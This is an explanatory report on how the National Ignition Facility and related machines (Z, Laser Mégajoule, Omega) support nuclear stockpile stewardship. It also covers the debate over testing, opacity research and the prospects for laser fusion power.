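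Every year the directors of the three weapons laboratories and the commander of US Strategic Command, which would use the weapons, separately advise the President on whether the stockpile needs a nuclear test. Scientists from a rival laboratory and an internal "red team" first review each design team's work. Prager and Córdova Carrizales (2026), in *Does nuclear stockpile stewardship's science diminish global security?*, describe a typical reliability standard as 90 per cent confidence that a warhead's yield will be within 10 per cent of its specified value. Miller stresses that the directors' statements are expert judgements and not proofs, and that this was also true when testing was allowed.

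### Compression, radiation flow, mixing and burn

In the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Energy's Inertial Confinement Fusion Program* (1997), the committee that endorsed NIF expected it to test many parts of the codes. Besides opacity, the committee wanted data on how materials compress, how radiation moves through them, how they mix and how fusion fuel burns.

The relationship between a material's pressure, density and temperature is its equation of state. One way to measure part of it is to send a shock wave through a sample and record two speeds, that of the shock (*U*) and that of the material moving behind it (*u*). Because mass and momentum are conserved,

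density after ÷ density before = *U* ÷ (*U* − *u*)

rise in pressure = density before × *U* × *u*

If a shock travels at 20 kilometres per second through a material as dense as diamond, and the material behind it moves at 10 kilometres per second, the shock doubles the material's density and raises its pressure to about 7 million atmospheres.

These two speeds do not give the temperature, which many experiments at such pressures did not measure. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026), a multi-year campaign has produced a way to measure it, particularly in plutonium. X-rays knock electrons out of the sample's atoms, and the electrons scatter off neighbouring atoms, which leaves ripples in the spectrum of absorbed X-rays. Hotter atoms vibrate more and make the ripples fainter.

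Livermore's plutonium experiments at NIF began with a wafer of non-weapons-grade plutonium the width of a poppy seed. NIF's first experiment with weapons-grade plutonium did not take place until April 2025, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *2025 Director’s Institutional Operational Excellence Award* (2025).

At millions of degrees, X-rays carry much of the energy from place to place. When they strike cold material, they heat its surface, which then lets more X-rays through, so the heat spreads inward. How fast it spreads depends on the material's opacity and on how much energy the material absorbs as it warms, so an experiment on radiation flow tests several models together. The hohlraum in the Los Alamos shot of June 2025 had windows so that later radiation-flow experiments could place samples outside them. Joseph Smidt, who helps lead the fusion programme at Los Alamos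 National Laboratory, said the shot showed how the laboratories' designs could create ignition conditions for answering questions about the stockpile.

Mixing, which spoiled many ignition attempts, is also a weakness of the weapons codes. The codes cannot calculate every swirl where two materials meet, so they use an approximate model with adjustable constants. The 1997 committee attributed much of the guesswork in weapons analysis to mixing and the instabilities that cause it. At NIF, physicists can start with a ripple of known size and watch it grow at densities and temperatures relevant to weapons. Brunton reports that a new instrument shows this growth in more detail than any previous instrument at the facility.

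Fusion burn was the hardest of these processes to study because, until NIF ignited its fuel, substantial burning in a dense plasma had occurred on Earth only inside weapons. The committee considered burning in contaminated fuel central to how weapons work and to how defects and ageing affect them. The failed repeats of the August 2021 shot were therefore still useful, since they gave weapons scientists measurements of how contamination affects burning near the ignition threshold.

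Fusion research also supplies some of the codes themselves. Drell, Callan and colleagues (1994) mention in an earlier JASON report, *Science Based Stockpile Stewardship*, that LASNEX, one of the most sophisticated codes for studying the effects of nuclear weapons, came out of the laser fusion programme. They expected the three-dimensional codes needed for ignition to be useful for warheads too.

In their JASON review, Drell and colleagues called NIF the most scientifically valuable of the facilities proposed for stewardship. *Stockpile Stewardship*, a critique by the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament group in New Mexico, objected that the review gave no reasons why the programme needed NIF. The objection has some merit, because much of the JASON case concerned fusion energy, astrophysics and the recruitment of good scientists, and a facility can be excellent for all three without being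 needed to maintain warheads.

Two years later, Hammer and colleagues expected NIF to contribute almost entirely to the long-term task of understanding ageing and remanufactured parts. They thought laser fusion could help in only a few cases with the urgent practical work of the 1990s, such as moving manufacturing skills out of closed factories and setting up inspections of old warheads. Three weapons designers who advised them worried that new facilities would take money from immediate needs. JASON shared the concern but still supported NIF.

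### Exposing plutonium to neutrons

Ignition lets researchers use NIF to see what an intense burst of neutrons does to materials placed nearby, without having to check a computer code first. A shot that yields 3.6 MJ releases about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ neutrons, nearly all within a tenth of a billionth of a second.

Scientists use these experiments to study survivability, meaning whether a warhead still works after exposure to radiation. A nuclear explosion near an incoming warhead, for instance from a nuclear-armed interceptor, would send neutrons and X-rays through it. These can heat its materials and disrupt its electronics even if the blast does no damage. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory says the aim is to assess whether US weapons could survive an adversary's missile defences and reach their targets.

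By December 2022, Livermore had a working sample holder for these experiments, which is sealed, fits close to the target and withstands the blast. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2023) planned to test simple materials first, then more complex samples, including stockpile components. Such experiments need a predictable yield, because a shot that produces half as much fusion delivers half as many neutrons. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2025) gave this as one reason for wanting more laser energy, which makes ignition less sensitive to small flaws.

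On 1 October 2025, a team exposed gram-scale samples of weapons-grade plutonium to a pulse of fusion neutrons. Some samples came from the plutonium core, or "pit", of an existing W87-0 warhead. Others came from a newly manufactured pit for the W87-1, a warhead the United States is developing for its next land-based missile. The team sealed the samples inside two layers of containment and removed them for analysis after the shot. According to AFCEA's *LLNL Experiment Marks Major Step Forward in Nuclear Weapons Modernization*, this was the first time anyone had exposed weapons-grade plutonium in this way. Using both pits lets scientists compare old plutonium with new, though Livermore has not published the results.

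Brunton told NIF's users in February 2026 that a recent ignition shot had supported the survivability certification of the W87-1. He was presumably referring to the October shot. The shot provided evidence for the certification but did not certify the warhead, which is still in development.

Most neutrons at NIF leave the fuel with close to 14 MeV, whereas a nuclear weapon's neutrons have a much wider range of energies. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *ATHENA's Thermonuclear Wisdom* (2025) describes how Livermore, the University of California, Berkeley, and the Air Force Institute of Technology have tried to reduce this difference. They have built assemblies of material that slow some of the neutrons before they reach the sample, so that the mix of energies is closer to that of a detonation.

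### How NIF divides its shots

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory divides the laser's time among four programmes, according to its user guide's *Time Allocation and Experiment Scheduling*: inertial confinement fusion, high-energy-density science for the stockpile, discovery science, and other national security work. None is for energy research. The laboratory's *Governance Plan* places both the fusion programme and the stockpile science under stockpile stewardship. Each year the laboratory's director sends NNSA a plan for using the facility.

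Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *National Ignition Facility*, part of its annual report for fiscal year 2016, gives an unusually full breakdown:

| Purpose | Shots in fiscal 2016 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stockpile high-energy-density science | 165 | 40% |
| Inertial confinement fusion | 146 | 35% |
| Discovery science | 38 | 9% |
| Developing new experimental capabilities | 35 | 8% |
| Other national security work | 33 | 8% |

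About three quarters of the shots therefore fell under stockpile stewardship. The proportions were similar the next year, when that year's edition of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *National Ignition Facility* listed 165 stockpile shots and 135 fusion shots out of 408. By comparison, weapons scientists paid for nearly 20 per cent of the shots on Nova in 1996.

The categories show who controls the time, but they do not reliably show who benefits. A fusion shot counts towards stewardship even if energy researchers are the most interested in the results. Shots also differ in how much preparation they need. Discovery science had about 8 per cent of the facility's time in 2015, according to slides by Herrmann (2015), then NIF's director. This was about half the maximum Livermore had originally planned. *What Does a Nuclear Fusion Breakthrough Mean for Energy Production*, an article by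 Spaulding (2022) for the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes the academic programme as limited and competitive. The programme's projects for 2026 include the plasma around black holes, the insides of white dwarf stars, and the nuclear reactions in massive stars.

NIF now has fewer shots to divide among its users. It averaged 337 a year between fiscal 2020 and 2024, according to *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2025), a report by congressional auditors at GAO. Livermore planned 380 shots for 2023 but fired 311, because ageing equipment caused more unplanned stoppages.

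### What a laser shot cannot show

A one-kiloton explosion releases about half a million times as much energy as NIF's record yield of 8.6 MJ. A small experiment can reach the right temperature and pressure, but only in a tiny volume and for a very short time. Its parts also differ in shape and arrangement from those of a warhead, so scientists can relate its results to a warhead only through a computer code. According to documents that GAO reviewed, closing "significant gaps" in weapons physics would take a yield of more than 200 MJ. No existing facility can approach that, and the planned upgrade of NIF would reach only a fraction of it. Brunton's slides place a facility with such yields in the 2040s.

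NIF cannot help answer some other questions. Drell and colleagues expected it to contribute nothing to understanding how a warhead's conventional explosives age, or to some questions about the mechanical behaviour of plutonium, which can be studied better in other experiments. The 1997 committee acknowledged that NIF would not directly test many real engineering problems, but hoped that a skilled scientist could learn the physics from NIF and apply good judgement to those problems. Prager and Córdova Carrizales, who think that stewardship feeds an arms race, cite a 2002 National Academies finding that the non-nuclear parts entirely determine the reliability of existing weapons. If so, better fusion physics adds little to the reliability of an unchanged warhead, and matters more for ageing, new parts and new designs.

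Only a full nuclear test can show whether every part of a warhead works together, so NIF cannot reveal a fault that arises only when the whole weapon operates. But Miller argues that even full tests showed less than people assume. No design was tested often enough to give meaningful statistics, and hardly any stockpiled weapon underwent a test resembling its intended use. A test could establish the yield and a few other overall results, but researchers could not observe most of what happened inside the exploding device. When a test failed, designers had to use simulations to find out why. NIF is better suited to studying individual processes because its instruments can measure them one at a time and researchers can repeat a shot with a single change.

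### The failed ignition campaign as a warning

A 2004 workshop report referred to the "imminent achievement of ignition" at NIF, but the first campaign ended far short of it in 2012. In *Stockpile stewardship in the light of national ignition campaign experience*, Sharp and Wood-Schultz (2017) see this as a warning about nuclear warheads. Sharp is a retired fellow of Los Alamos, and Wood-Schultz's career there included predicting and analysing nuclear tests.

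Sharp and Wood-Schultz argue that the ignition campaign and stockpile stewardship have the same weakness. For most of the campaign, scientists relied on simulations and on experiments that tested parts of the problem at several facilities. They tested complete targets on NIF only at the very end, and these repeatedly failed. Until then, they had no proven way to discover that their expectations were wrong. Stockpile stewardship also relies on simulations and partial experiments, but never tests the complete system. Sharp and Wood-Schultz conclude that it cannot control the risk of being seriously wrong about a warhead, and that nuclear testing is the only proven way to do so.

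Weapons scientists are wary of codes adjusted to fit known results. A code needs adjusting because some of its predictions were wrong. The adjusted version may match every existing experiment, but only a new experiment can show whether it still works under different conditions.

The 1997 committee wrote that significant surprises at NIF might be an objective sign of inadequacies in stewardship. By that standard, the failed campaign was evidence against the codes.

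Other experts have been more confident. A National Academies report from 2012, the year the campaign ended, found that the United States could maintain its weapons without testing if it committed enough resources, according to *Stockpile stewardship past, present, and future*. Miller reached a similar conclusion in 2025, replying to Mark Schneider, an analyst who wants to resume testing. His arguments are also relevant to Sharp and Wood-Schultz's, although he was not answering them.

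His main point is that stewardship stays close to designs the United States has already tested. The ignition campaign tried to do something no laboratory had done, while a refurbished warhead, he says, is no newer than a restored 1980s Chevrolet. The laboratories also increase the warheads' margins against failure wherever they can. The 2012 ignition capsules had no record of success and turned out to have no margin.

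This is a good answer for old warheads with small changes, but a weaker one for the next generation. Miller himself writes that the programme is beginning to consider designs that differ in some details from tested ones, though he expects them to remain within well-tested limits. The more a design differs from tested ones, the more the estimate of its margin depends on the codes whose reliability is in question.

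Miller also sees the ignition of December 2022 as a vindication of stewardship, because NIF succeeded with the same combination of simulation, measurement and materials science. But NIF's scientists reached ignition by firing at complete targets for a decade and correcting their designs after each failure. Even the successful forecast for December 2022 depended on a nearly identical shot in September. This shows that the codes can become good when full-scale experiments keep correcting them, which is close to what Sharp and Wood-Schultz argued.

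This does not mean the United States should resume testing. Schneider claims that one year of NIF's operating budget, about $400 million, would pay for enough tests to assure the stockpile. Miller replies that the 1985 testing budget would be about $1.65 billion in today's money, and that new regulations would probably raise the cost. He also argues that a few demonstration tests would probably succeed and could make designers more complacent. He considers overconfidence the main risk at the laboratories and thinks only a large programme with difficult designs and real failures would cure it, but he considers the cost unjustified. He recommends instead that outside experts with access to the secret data review the basis for confidence in the stockpile. He says the last such review was in 1999.

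## How do the Z machine, Laser Mégajoule and similar facilities compare?

NIF is still the only machine to have ignited fusion fuel, but the United States and France run three others for much the same reasons. The Z machine in New Mexico crushes its targets with a huge electric current. Laser Mégajoule, near Bordeaux, is the French counterpart to NIF and had 128 of its planned 176 beams working in 2025. The Omega laser in Rochester, New York, delivers about a seventieth of NIF's energy but fires several times as often. Nuclear weapons programmes fund all three machines, which are also open to outside scientists. Astronomers and weapons scientists have spent more than a decade studying one result from Z, a measurement of how strongly hot iron absorbs X-rays.

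### How the Z machine works

Sandia National Laboratories, the third US weapons laboratory alongside Livermore and Los Alamos, runs Z in Albuquerque. The machine stores electrical energy and then releases it in a very short, very large pulse of current, a technique called pulsed power.

According to Sandia National Laboratories' *How Does the Z Machine Work?*, the machine stores its energy in 36 banks of 60 capacitors, devices that hold electric charge. The operators charge the capacitors side by side to 85,000 volts. Switches then connect the 60 in each bank end to end, so their voltages add up to 5.1 million volts. Together the banks hold 20 MJ, or 23 MJ at a higher setting, roughly the energy in two thirds of a litre of petrol.

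The rest of the machine shortens the pulse. Each bank empties into a large cylinder of water, which acts as a second capacitor and takes about 1.5 millionths of a second to charge. A laser then triggers a switch that passes the charge to another water-filled cylinder, and from there it sparks across gaps in the water. The current now rises in 200 billionths of a second, and each of the 36 lines carries about 700,000 amperes. The total is about 25 million amperes, close to the 26 million that Sandia National Laboratories' *About Z* gives for the whole machine. Nested steel cones, a centimetre apart near the centre, carry the combined current through a vacuum to the target. Staff have to refurbish the cones after each shot, and Z fires about 200 times a year.

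A current flowing along a cylinder creates a magnetic field around it, and the field squeezes the cylinder inward. With the current in millions of amperes and the radius in millimetres,

field in tesla = 200 × current ÷ radius

pressure in atmospheres ≈ 4 × field²

At a current of 26 million amperes and a radius of 3 mm, the magnetic field is about 1,700 tesla, several hundred times that of a hospital MRI scanner, and the pressure is about 12 million atmospheres. If the cylinder shrinks to half that radius and the current stays the same, the pressure quadruples.

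To produce X-rays, physicists use a cylinder of hundreds of tungsten wires, each thinner than a hair. The current turns the wires into plasma, which the magnetic field drives inward until it collides with itself along the central axis, known as the z axis, after which the machine is named. The collision gives off up to 2.7 MJ of X-rays at a peak power of 350 trillion watts. More than a tenth of the stored energy comes out as X-rays, whereas NIF turns less than 1 per cent of its electricity into laser light. But Z's current takes about 100 billionths of a second to crush a target, while a diamond capsule at NIF implodes in seven or eight.

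Weapons scientists also use Z to squeeze materials without X-rays. Each of the 36 switches has its own laser, so operators can stagger the lines and raise the pressure gradually instead of in one shock. Z's X-rays are useful for checking whether components survive radiation. *Inertial Confinement Fusion Is Key to America’s Nuclear Deterrent* calls Z indispensable for this testing. Creedon, Heinrichs and Remler wrote the paper for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, to argue for more spending on such machines.

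### Magnetised-liner fusion

Sandia's main fusion experiment on Z is magnetised liner inertial fusion, or MagLIF. The liner is a small metal tube full of fuel. *Exploring magnetized liner inertial fusion with a semi-analytic model* (2015) describes the original design, a beryllium tube 5 mm long and about 7 mm wide, with a wall a little over half a millimetre thick.

In a shot, coils first fill the tube with a magnetic field that runs along its length. A laser beam then enters through a plastic window at one end and heats the fuel (to about 3 million degrees in the original design). Finally, Z's current crushes the tube.

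The tube moves inward much more slowly than a NIF capsule, so the fuel has more time to lose heat. The laser and the magnetic field compensate for this. The laser preheats the fuel, so it needs less compression to reach fusion temperatures. The field, which strengthens as the tube squeezes it along with the fuel, keeps charged particles from carrying heat to the metal wall.

The first complete experiments produced up to 2 × 10¹² neutrons. By 2020 the record was about 10¹³, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *MagLIF output increases by order of magnitude*. The team had strengthened the magnetic field by half, tripled the laser energy and raised the current from 16 to 20 million amperes. Some of the improvement came from thinning the plastic window, which had been absorbing much of the laser's energy. Tests of how much pressure different windows could stand showed that the thickness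 could be roughly halved.

Sandia National Laboratories' record shot used pure deuterium, which is easier to handle than a mixture with tritium but reacts far less readily. The shot produced 10¹³ neutrons, which corresponds to about 12 joules of fusion energy. Sandia gives the yield as 2 kJ, the team's estimate of what the same implosion would have released with deuterium and tritium. Even 2 kJ is a ten-thousandth of the energy in the capacitors.

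Slides from Sandia National Laboratories set a goal of 10 kJ for 2020 and about 100 kJ after that, again as converted figures. The larger goal required 22 to 23 million amperes, a field of 25 to 30 tesla and 6 kJ of laser heating, and Z could not yet provide all of these in one shot. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (2025), a survey of fusion results, credits MagLIF with a record combination of density, temperature and confinement time. The fuel in that shot reached about 30 million degrees, well below the roughly 50 million at which self-heating can overtake X-ray losses in a clean implosion of deuterium and tritium.

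MagLIF has done better at matching predictions than at producing energy. Matt Gomez, who led the 2020 work, said theory had accurately predicted the increase in output. He took this as support for building a larger machine, and several private companies now hope to build one. But the prediction covered a modest change in current, and the implosions become harder to stabilize as the forces grow.

### Laser Mégajoule and the French Simulation programme

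France suspended nuclear testing in 1992, resumed it in 1995 and ended it for good in January 1996. The military applications division of the CEA, the French atomic energy commission, runs the Simulation programme that replaced testing. According to a fact sheet from Energethique, the programme's aim is to reproduce by calculation how a nuclear device works. Two experimental facilities supply measurements for this work. EPURE takes X-ray pictures of the early, non-nuclear stage of a weapon, and Laser Mégajoule (LMJ) covers the physics of the later stages.

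American officials usually describe stewardship as looking after existing warheads, while the French speak more directly about new ones. CEA (2026) says the Simulation programme is meant to design and guarantee the French deterrent, and that LMJ recreates conditions found in the fusion stage of weapons and at the centre of stars. According to Energethique, France has already used the programme to guarantee its present air-launched and submarine-launched warheads and is using it to prepare their successors.

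LMJ works much as NIF does. Quiévy (2025), in *CEA Essais Dissuasion Nucléaire Laser Mégajoule*, lists the steps of a shot. Operators align the beams, the instruments and the target at the centre of the chamber, rehearse the shot without amplifying the light, and then charge the amplifiers. The beams form and gain their energy in about 3 millionths of a second and act on the target for about a billionth of a second.

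CEA fired the Laser Mégajoule's first group of beams in 2014 and has added more since. The laser had 88 beams delivering up to 330 kJ in 2024, according to *Le laser Megajoule* (2024), and 128 beams delivering 450 kJ in 2025, according to Mahieu's *Accélération laser-plasma sur LMJ-PETAL* (2025). The finished laser should have 176 beams and deliver up to 1.3 MJ.

Adding beams will not be enough to reach that figure. In 2025 each beam supplied about 3.5 kJ, so 176 beams would deliver only about 620 kJ. CEA also has to double the energy of each beam, which puts more strain on the optics. Damage to the final optics forced Livermore to run NIF at lower energy in 2026.

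Livermore devoted NIF's first years largely to attempting ignition, while CEA put secret weapons research first at LMJ and treated fusion energy as a sideline, as Clery reported in *Laser fusion, with a difference* (*Science*, 2015). CEA has published a photograph of the beams entering a fusion hohlraum, but there seems to be no public figure for the fusion yield of any LMJ shot. Ignition at LMJ's present energies would be surprising. The lowest laser energy at which NIF has ignited fuel is 1.9 MJ, which is four times what LMJ delivered in 2025 and nearly 50% more than its planned maximum. To reach ignition with less energy, CEA would need a considerably more efficient target than Livermore's.

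Academics use LMJ mainly together with PETAL, a separate laser that fires into the same chamber. PETAL's single beam carries up to 750 joules, far less than LMJ's beams, but delivers them in as little as half a trillionth of a second. Its power therefore reaches about a quadrillion watts, more than twice what all of LMJ's beams are meant to reach together. In the experiment Mahieu describes, PETAL fires into a jet of helium and accelerates electrons to nearly the speed of light.

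It is unclear what share of LMJ's time academics get, but France has built a research community around the laser. The national research agency CNRS, the University of Bordeaux and CEA jointly founded the CELIA laboratory in Bordeaux. It has more than 40 researchers working on laser fusion and related topics, according to Innovation News Network's *CELIA*.

### Omega, and how the machines compare

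NNSA sponsors Omega, which belongs to the University of Rochester and has been in use since 1995. Its 60 beams deliver about 30 kJ. Its strength is that it can fire many shots. The Laboratory for Laser Energetics' *LLE In Focus* (2026) reports 442 shots in the second quarter of fiscal 2025, including those on a companion laser, Omega EP. NIF averages 337 in a whole year. Scientists can therefore try out an instrument or an idea at Omega before they ask for time on NIF.

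Omega is also the main centre for direct drive, in which the beams strike the capsule itself. Direct drive can deliver more than 90 per cent of the laser energy to the capsule, compared with about 20 per cent in a hohlraum. The light pushes the capsule inward less efficiently than X-rays do, but the Rochester physicists calculate that direct drive could still give the imploding shell up to four times as much energy.

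Two problems have kept direct drive from igniting. Bright speckles in each laser beam imprint a pattern on the capsule, and the pattern grows as the shell accelerates. The light also sets off waves in the plasma around the capsule, which scatter light away from the target and send fast electrons into the fuel. Rochester's physicists think the remedy is a laser with a broad range of wavelengths and much smoother beams. NIF has neither, so they cannot simply try the method there at full energy.

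In Omega's best-known fusion result, reported in 2024, direct-drive implosions released more fusion energy than the hot spot contained. *Opportunities in Pulsed Magnetic Fusion Energy* (2024) lists this result among recent advances. A hot spot at Omega holds about 1 kJ, so the yield was probably a few per cent of the laser energy.

| | NIF | Z | Laser Mégajoule | Omega |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | United States | United States | France | United States |
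| Driver | Laser, 192 beams | Pulsed power | Laser, 128 beams in 2025 (176 planned) | Laser, 60 beams |
| Energy or current | 1.9 MJ limit in early 2026, 2.2 MJ before | 26 million amperes from 20–23 MJ of stored energy | 0.45 MJ in 2025 (1.3 MJ planned) | 0.03 MJ |
| Owner | Department of Energy; Livermore runs it | Department of Energy; Sandia runs it | CEA | University of Rochester; NNSA sponsors it |
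| Declared missions | Stockpile stewardship, fusion, basic science | Weapons research, fusion, high-energy-density physics | Designing and guaranteeing the French deterrent; some academic research | Direct-drive fusion, high-energy-density physics, training |
| Best fusion result | 8.6 MJ, target gain 4.13 (April 2025) | About 2 kJ, converted from deuterium shots | No public yield | More fusion energy than the hot spot contained |
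| Outside access | Discovery science, with at least eight projects in 2026 | Universities, foreign laboratories and companies, through joint projects | Academic experiments, mainly with PETAL | National Laser Users' Facility and other basic science programmes |

The entry for companies at Z covers firms such as Pacific Fusion (2026), which tested simple aluminium and plastic targets there under a research agreement with Sandia.

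Russia has planned a NIF-class laser, UFL-2M, at its weapons laboratory in Sarov, but little about its progress is public. China is building a laser that Creedon and colleagues expect to be at least 50 per cent larger than NIF.

### Iron, the Sun and weapons codes

Energy from the Sun's core travels most of the way out as radiation. Farther from the centre, the gas is cooler and its atoms keep more of their electrons, so they absorb more of it. Eventually radiation can no longer carry all the energy, and the gas begins to churn. Astronomers can locate this boundary precisely from sound waves that cross the Sun. Around 2005, new measurements lowered the estimated amounts of oxygen and other heavy elements in the Sun. Solar models then had too little material absorbing X-rays, and they put the boundary in the wrong place.

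Either the new amounts were wrong or the elements absorbed more strongly than theory predicted. Oxygen and iron together account for nearly half of the opacity at the boundary, according to *Solar chemical composition* (2026). Nobody had measured iron's opacity at the boundary's temperature of about 2.2 million degrees, so the models relied on calculated values.

To measure how strongly hot iron absorbs X-rays, James Bailey's group at Sandia placed a thin sample of iron and magnesium in the path of the X-rays from a collapsing wire array on Z. The X-rays both heated and backlit the sample, and spectrometers recorded how much of each wavelength came through. The group used the magnesium's absorption to determine the sample's temperature and density.

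The results agreed well with theory at about 1.8 million degrees, but not above 2.1 million degrees and at higher density. The hotter, denser iron absorbed 30 to 400 per cent more than the usual estimates, depending on the wavelength, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *‘Iron Sun’ is not a rock band*. Much of the excess was in the gaps between iron's strong absorption lines, where X-rays should, in theory, get through easily. These gaps matter because most of a star's energy escapes through them. *Solar chemical composition* estimates that the extra absorption would remove about half of the disagreement between solar models and observations.

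The measurement bears on what astronomers know about the Sun's composition and how the Sun works. It also bears on what they know about other stars, because they often use the Sun's composition as a standard. A related experiment on oxygen could change the estimated ages of white dwarfs, the cooling remains of dead stars, the oldest of which astronomers use to estimate the galaxy's age. If white dwarfs' outer layers absorb more radiation than expected, the stars cool more slowly and are older than estimated.

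Weapons scientists want to know whether they can trust the theory used to calculate opacity, which determines how much energy passes from radiation to matter in their codes (Heeter 2022, *Opacity Measurements on the National Ignition Facility*). Iron probably matters less to them than the calculation methods, because similar methods supply the opacities of heavier elements. If the theory fails for iron, a comparatively manageable element, those other values become doubtful too. An astronomer could put the measured iron opacity into a solar model, but a weapons scientist also needs to know why the prediction was wrong in order to correct it for other materials.

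Opacity also matters to fusion researchers. In *Resolving discrepancies in bang-time predictions for indirect-drive ICF experiments on the NIF*, Swadling, Farmer and colleagues (2025) studied why simulations of NIF's hohlraums get the moment of peak fusion wrong by 300 trillionths of a second, several times the length of the burn in the December 2022 shot. When they lowered the opacity of the more energetic X-rays by 13 per cent in the code, the error fell to 100 trillionths. This shows how much a modest error in opacity can matter, but it does not settle the iron question, because the hohlraum wall is in a different physical state from the iron samples.

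Many theorists doubted the Z result, with some reason. Some of the absorption happens when X-rays knock electrons out of atoms. Hot iron has already lost many of its electrons, so it should absorb less this way than cold iron, but in some of the Z data it absorbs more. Heeter, a Livermore physicist, said the theorists' reluctance was justified.

Sandia has since ruled out some possible errors. The group repeated the experiment with chromium and nickel, which are close to iron in the periodic table. According to Kroupp and Queller's *X-Ray Spectral Imaging Probes How Sun-Like Plasma Blocks Light*, some of the disagreements appeared in all three elements, some only in chromium and iron, and some only in iron. A simple fault in the apparatus would probably have affected all three in the same way. The sample might also have changed during the 2.8 billionths of a second for which the X-ray source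 shone, so that the film recorded a blur of different conditions. Guillaume Loisel, Bailey and colleagues tested this with a much faster camera, and report in *First Measurement of Z Opacity Sample Evolution near Solar Interior Conditions* that the changes are too small to explain the gap.

Recent calculations have also moved closer to the data. Those in *The Opacity Project* (2025) fill in some of the gaps between iron's absorption lines, though the results are preliminary. *Plasma screening and configuration interaction effects induced large enhancement on L-shell photoionization* (2026) includes the effect of the surrounding plasma on each atom and a fuller treatment of how the atom's electrons interact. These changes raise iron's calculated opacity by 25 to 30 per cent and bring it close to the Z measurement over part of the spectrum. The paper notes that adjusting the assumed temperature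 and density can also improve the match, so the agreement is less impressive than it first looks.

The best check on Z's iron measurements is to use a different machine, and six laboratories are measuring iron at NIF with a method that shares few of Z's possible faults. Up to 96 laser beams heat a hohlraum containing the sample, a 1 mm by 2 mm strip between layers of plastic. The other 96 strike a hollow plastic ball about 3 cm away, which emits X-rays for 0.3 billionths of a second. Instruments measure the sample's temperature and expansion through a slot in the side of the hohlraum, without relying on the atomic theory being tested.

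The main difficulty is that the hot target glows in X-rays too. The team has to subtract this glow from both readings:

fraction transmitted = (X-rays through the sample − glow) ÷ (X-rays past the sample − glow)

Suppose the detector reads 50 with the sample and 100 without it, and the glow adds equally to both readings. If the glow is 10, subtracting it from both shows that the sample transmits 44 per cent. If the glow is really 20, the sample transmits 37.5 per cent, and its opacity is 21 per cent higher. The team must measure the opacity to within 10 per cent to match the accuracy of Z.

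In 2022 Heeter presented preliminary NIF data in which iron and oxygen were more opaque than expected, much as on Z. He warned that the numbers would change and asked other physicists to look for errors. *Progress on Opacity Measurements at Stellar Interior Conditions*, by Heeter, Perry and colleagues, reports later NIF data in which iron again absorbed more than theory predicts at higher densities. *Overview of the Opacity-on-NIF Experiments and Recent Progress*, by Heeter, Johns and colleagues, reports that the team has since measured its uncertainties and corrected the known errors for shots at around 1.7 million degrees.

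These results support Sandia, but they do not yet cover the temperatures at which Z's measurements disagreed most with theory, because the glow had made hotter measurements impossible. In *First Results from the Time Resolved Opacity Spectrometer on the NIF*, Opachich, Kozlowski and colleagues report that NIF's new spectrometer records only a brief interval around the flash and removes up to 80 per cent of the unwanted signal. Kozlowski reports the instrument's first iron data in *First results of opacity measurements of Fe using OpSpecTR*. The team took the data at the cooler, less dense conditions where Z and theory already agreed, to test the instrument before the hotter shots.

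## How far does NIF advance fusion as a source of electricity?

NIF has shown that a small capsule of fuel can ignite and release more energy than the laser delivers to it. A power station would need about 24 times NIF's best target gain. It would also need a laser that wastes much less electricity and fires ten times a second instead of about once a day. It would have to make its own tritium and use nearly a million targets a day, each costing well under a dollar. Several companies are trying to build such plants, one of them with Livermore's help, and some expect to sell to the nuclear weapons programme before they sell any electricity.

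### The gain a plant needs

A laser fusion plant would drop a target into a chamber, hit it with the beams and use the heat to drive a turbine. Part of the electricity would go back to the laser for the next shot. The size of that part depends on three things:

share of output fed back = 1 ÷ (laser efficiency × conversion efficiency × target gain)

A laser that turns 10 per cent of its electricity into light needs 10 MJ of electricity to produce 1 MJ of light. If the target gain is 100, the target releases 100 MJ, and a turbine that turns 40 per cent of the heat into electricity makes 40 MJ. The laser uses a quarter of that, and the plant can sell the other 30 MJ. This leaves out the electricity that pumps and refrigerators would use, and the extra heat that neutrons would release in the material around the chamber. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of the Prospects for Inertial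 Fusion Energy* (2013) also puts the gain a commercial plant would need at about 100.

At a gain of 25, the same plant would produce just enough electricity to run its laser. At NIF's record gain of 4.13, it would produce about a sixth of the electricity the laser used. NIF's laser is far less than 10 per cent efficient, and a plant that used it would need a gain of between 1,500 and 2,000 to run the laser on a quarter of the plant's electricity.

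| | NIF | Example plant, 1 GW before feeding the laser |
|---|---|---|
| Target gain | 4.13 (record) | 100 |
| Laser efficiency | 0.5–0.7% | 10% |
| Laser energy per shot | 2.08 MJ (record shot) | 2.5 MJ |
| Yield per shot | 8.6 MJ (record) | 250 MJ |
| Firing rate | about 340 shots a year | 10 shots a second |
| Fuel per target | 0.22 mg (December 2022) | about 2.5 mg, if 30% of it burns |

The laser energy in the two columns is almost the same, so the difference in yield has to come from the target. Better capsules of the present size could not supply it, because the gain would have been only 36 even if all the fuel in the December 2022 capsule had burned. A plant therefore needs capsules with perhaps ten times as much fuel, compressed with little more laser energy than NIF uses today. Livermore's planned upgrade would yield 30 MJ from 2.6 MJ of light, a gain of about 12.

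The laser is the easier part to improve. NIF's designers chose to energise the glass with flash lamps, which give off light of many colours, most of which the glass cannot use. The waste heat builds up in the glass, which has to cool for hours between shots. Laser diodes, which are small semiconductor lasers, waste much less energy because they can supply light of a colour the glass absorbs. They were too expensive for a laser of NIF's size in the 1990s, and they would still be one of the main costs of any plant that used them.

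### Targets at a dollar a shot

A plant that generates 1 GW at ten shots a second produces 100 MJ of electricity per shot, or 27.8 kilowatt-hours, worth about $1.40 at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. The laser uses a quarter of this electricity, which leaves about $1.04 worth to sell. That revenue has to pay for the target, staff, repairs and interest on the building, so a target can hardly cost more than 20 or 30 cents.

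The diamond shells in NIF's targets take months of labour to make, according to *Reflections on the thermonuclear ignition at Lawrence Livermore Laboratory*, a December 2022 commentary by Arjun Makhijani. He works at the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research, a group critical of nuclear power and nuclear weapons. A power plant using ten targets a second would need 864,000 a day. The National Research Council's committee called the step from research targets to cheap mass production a very large extrapolation.

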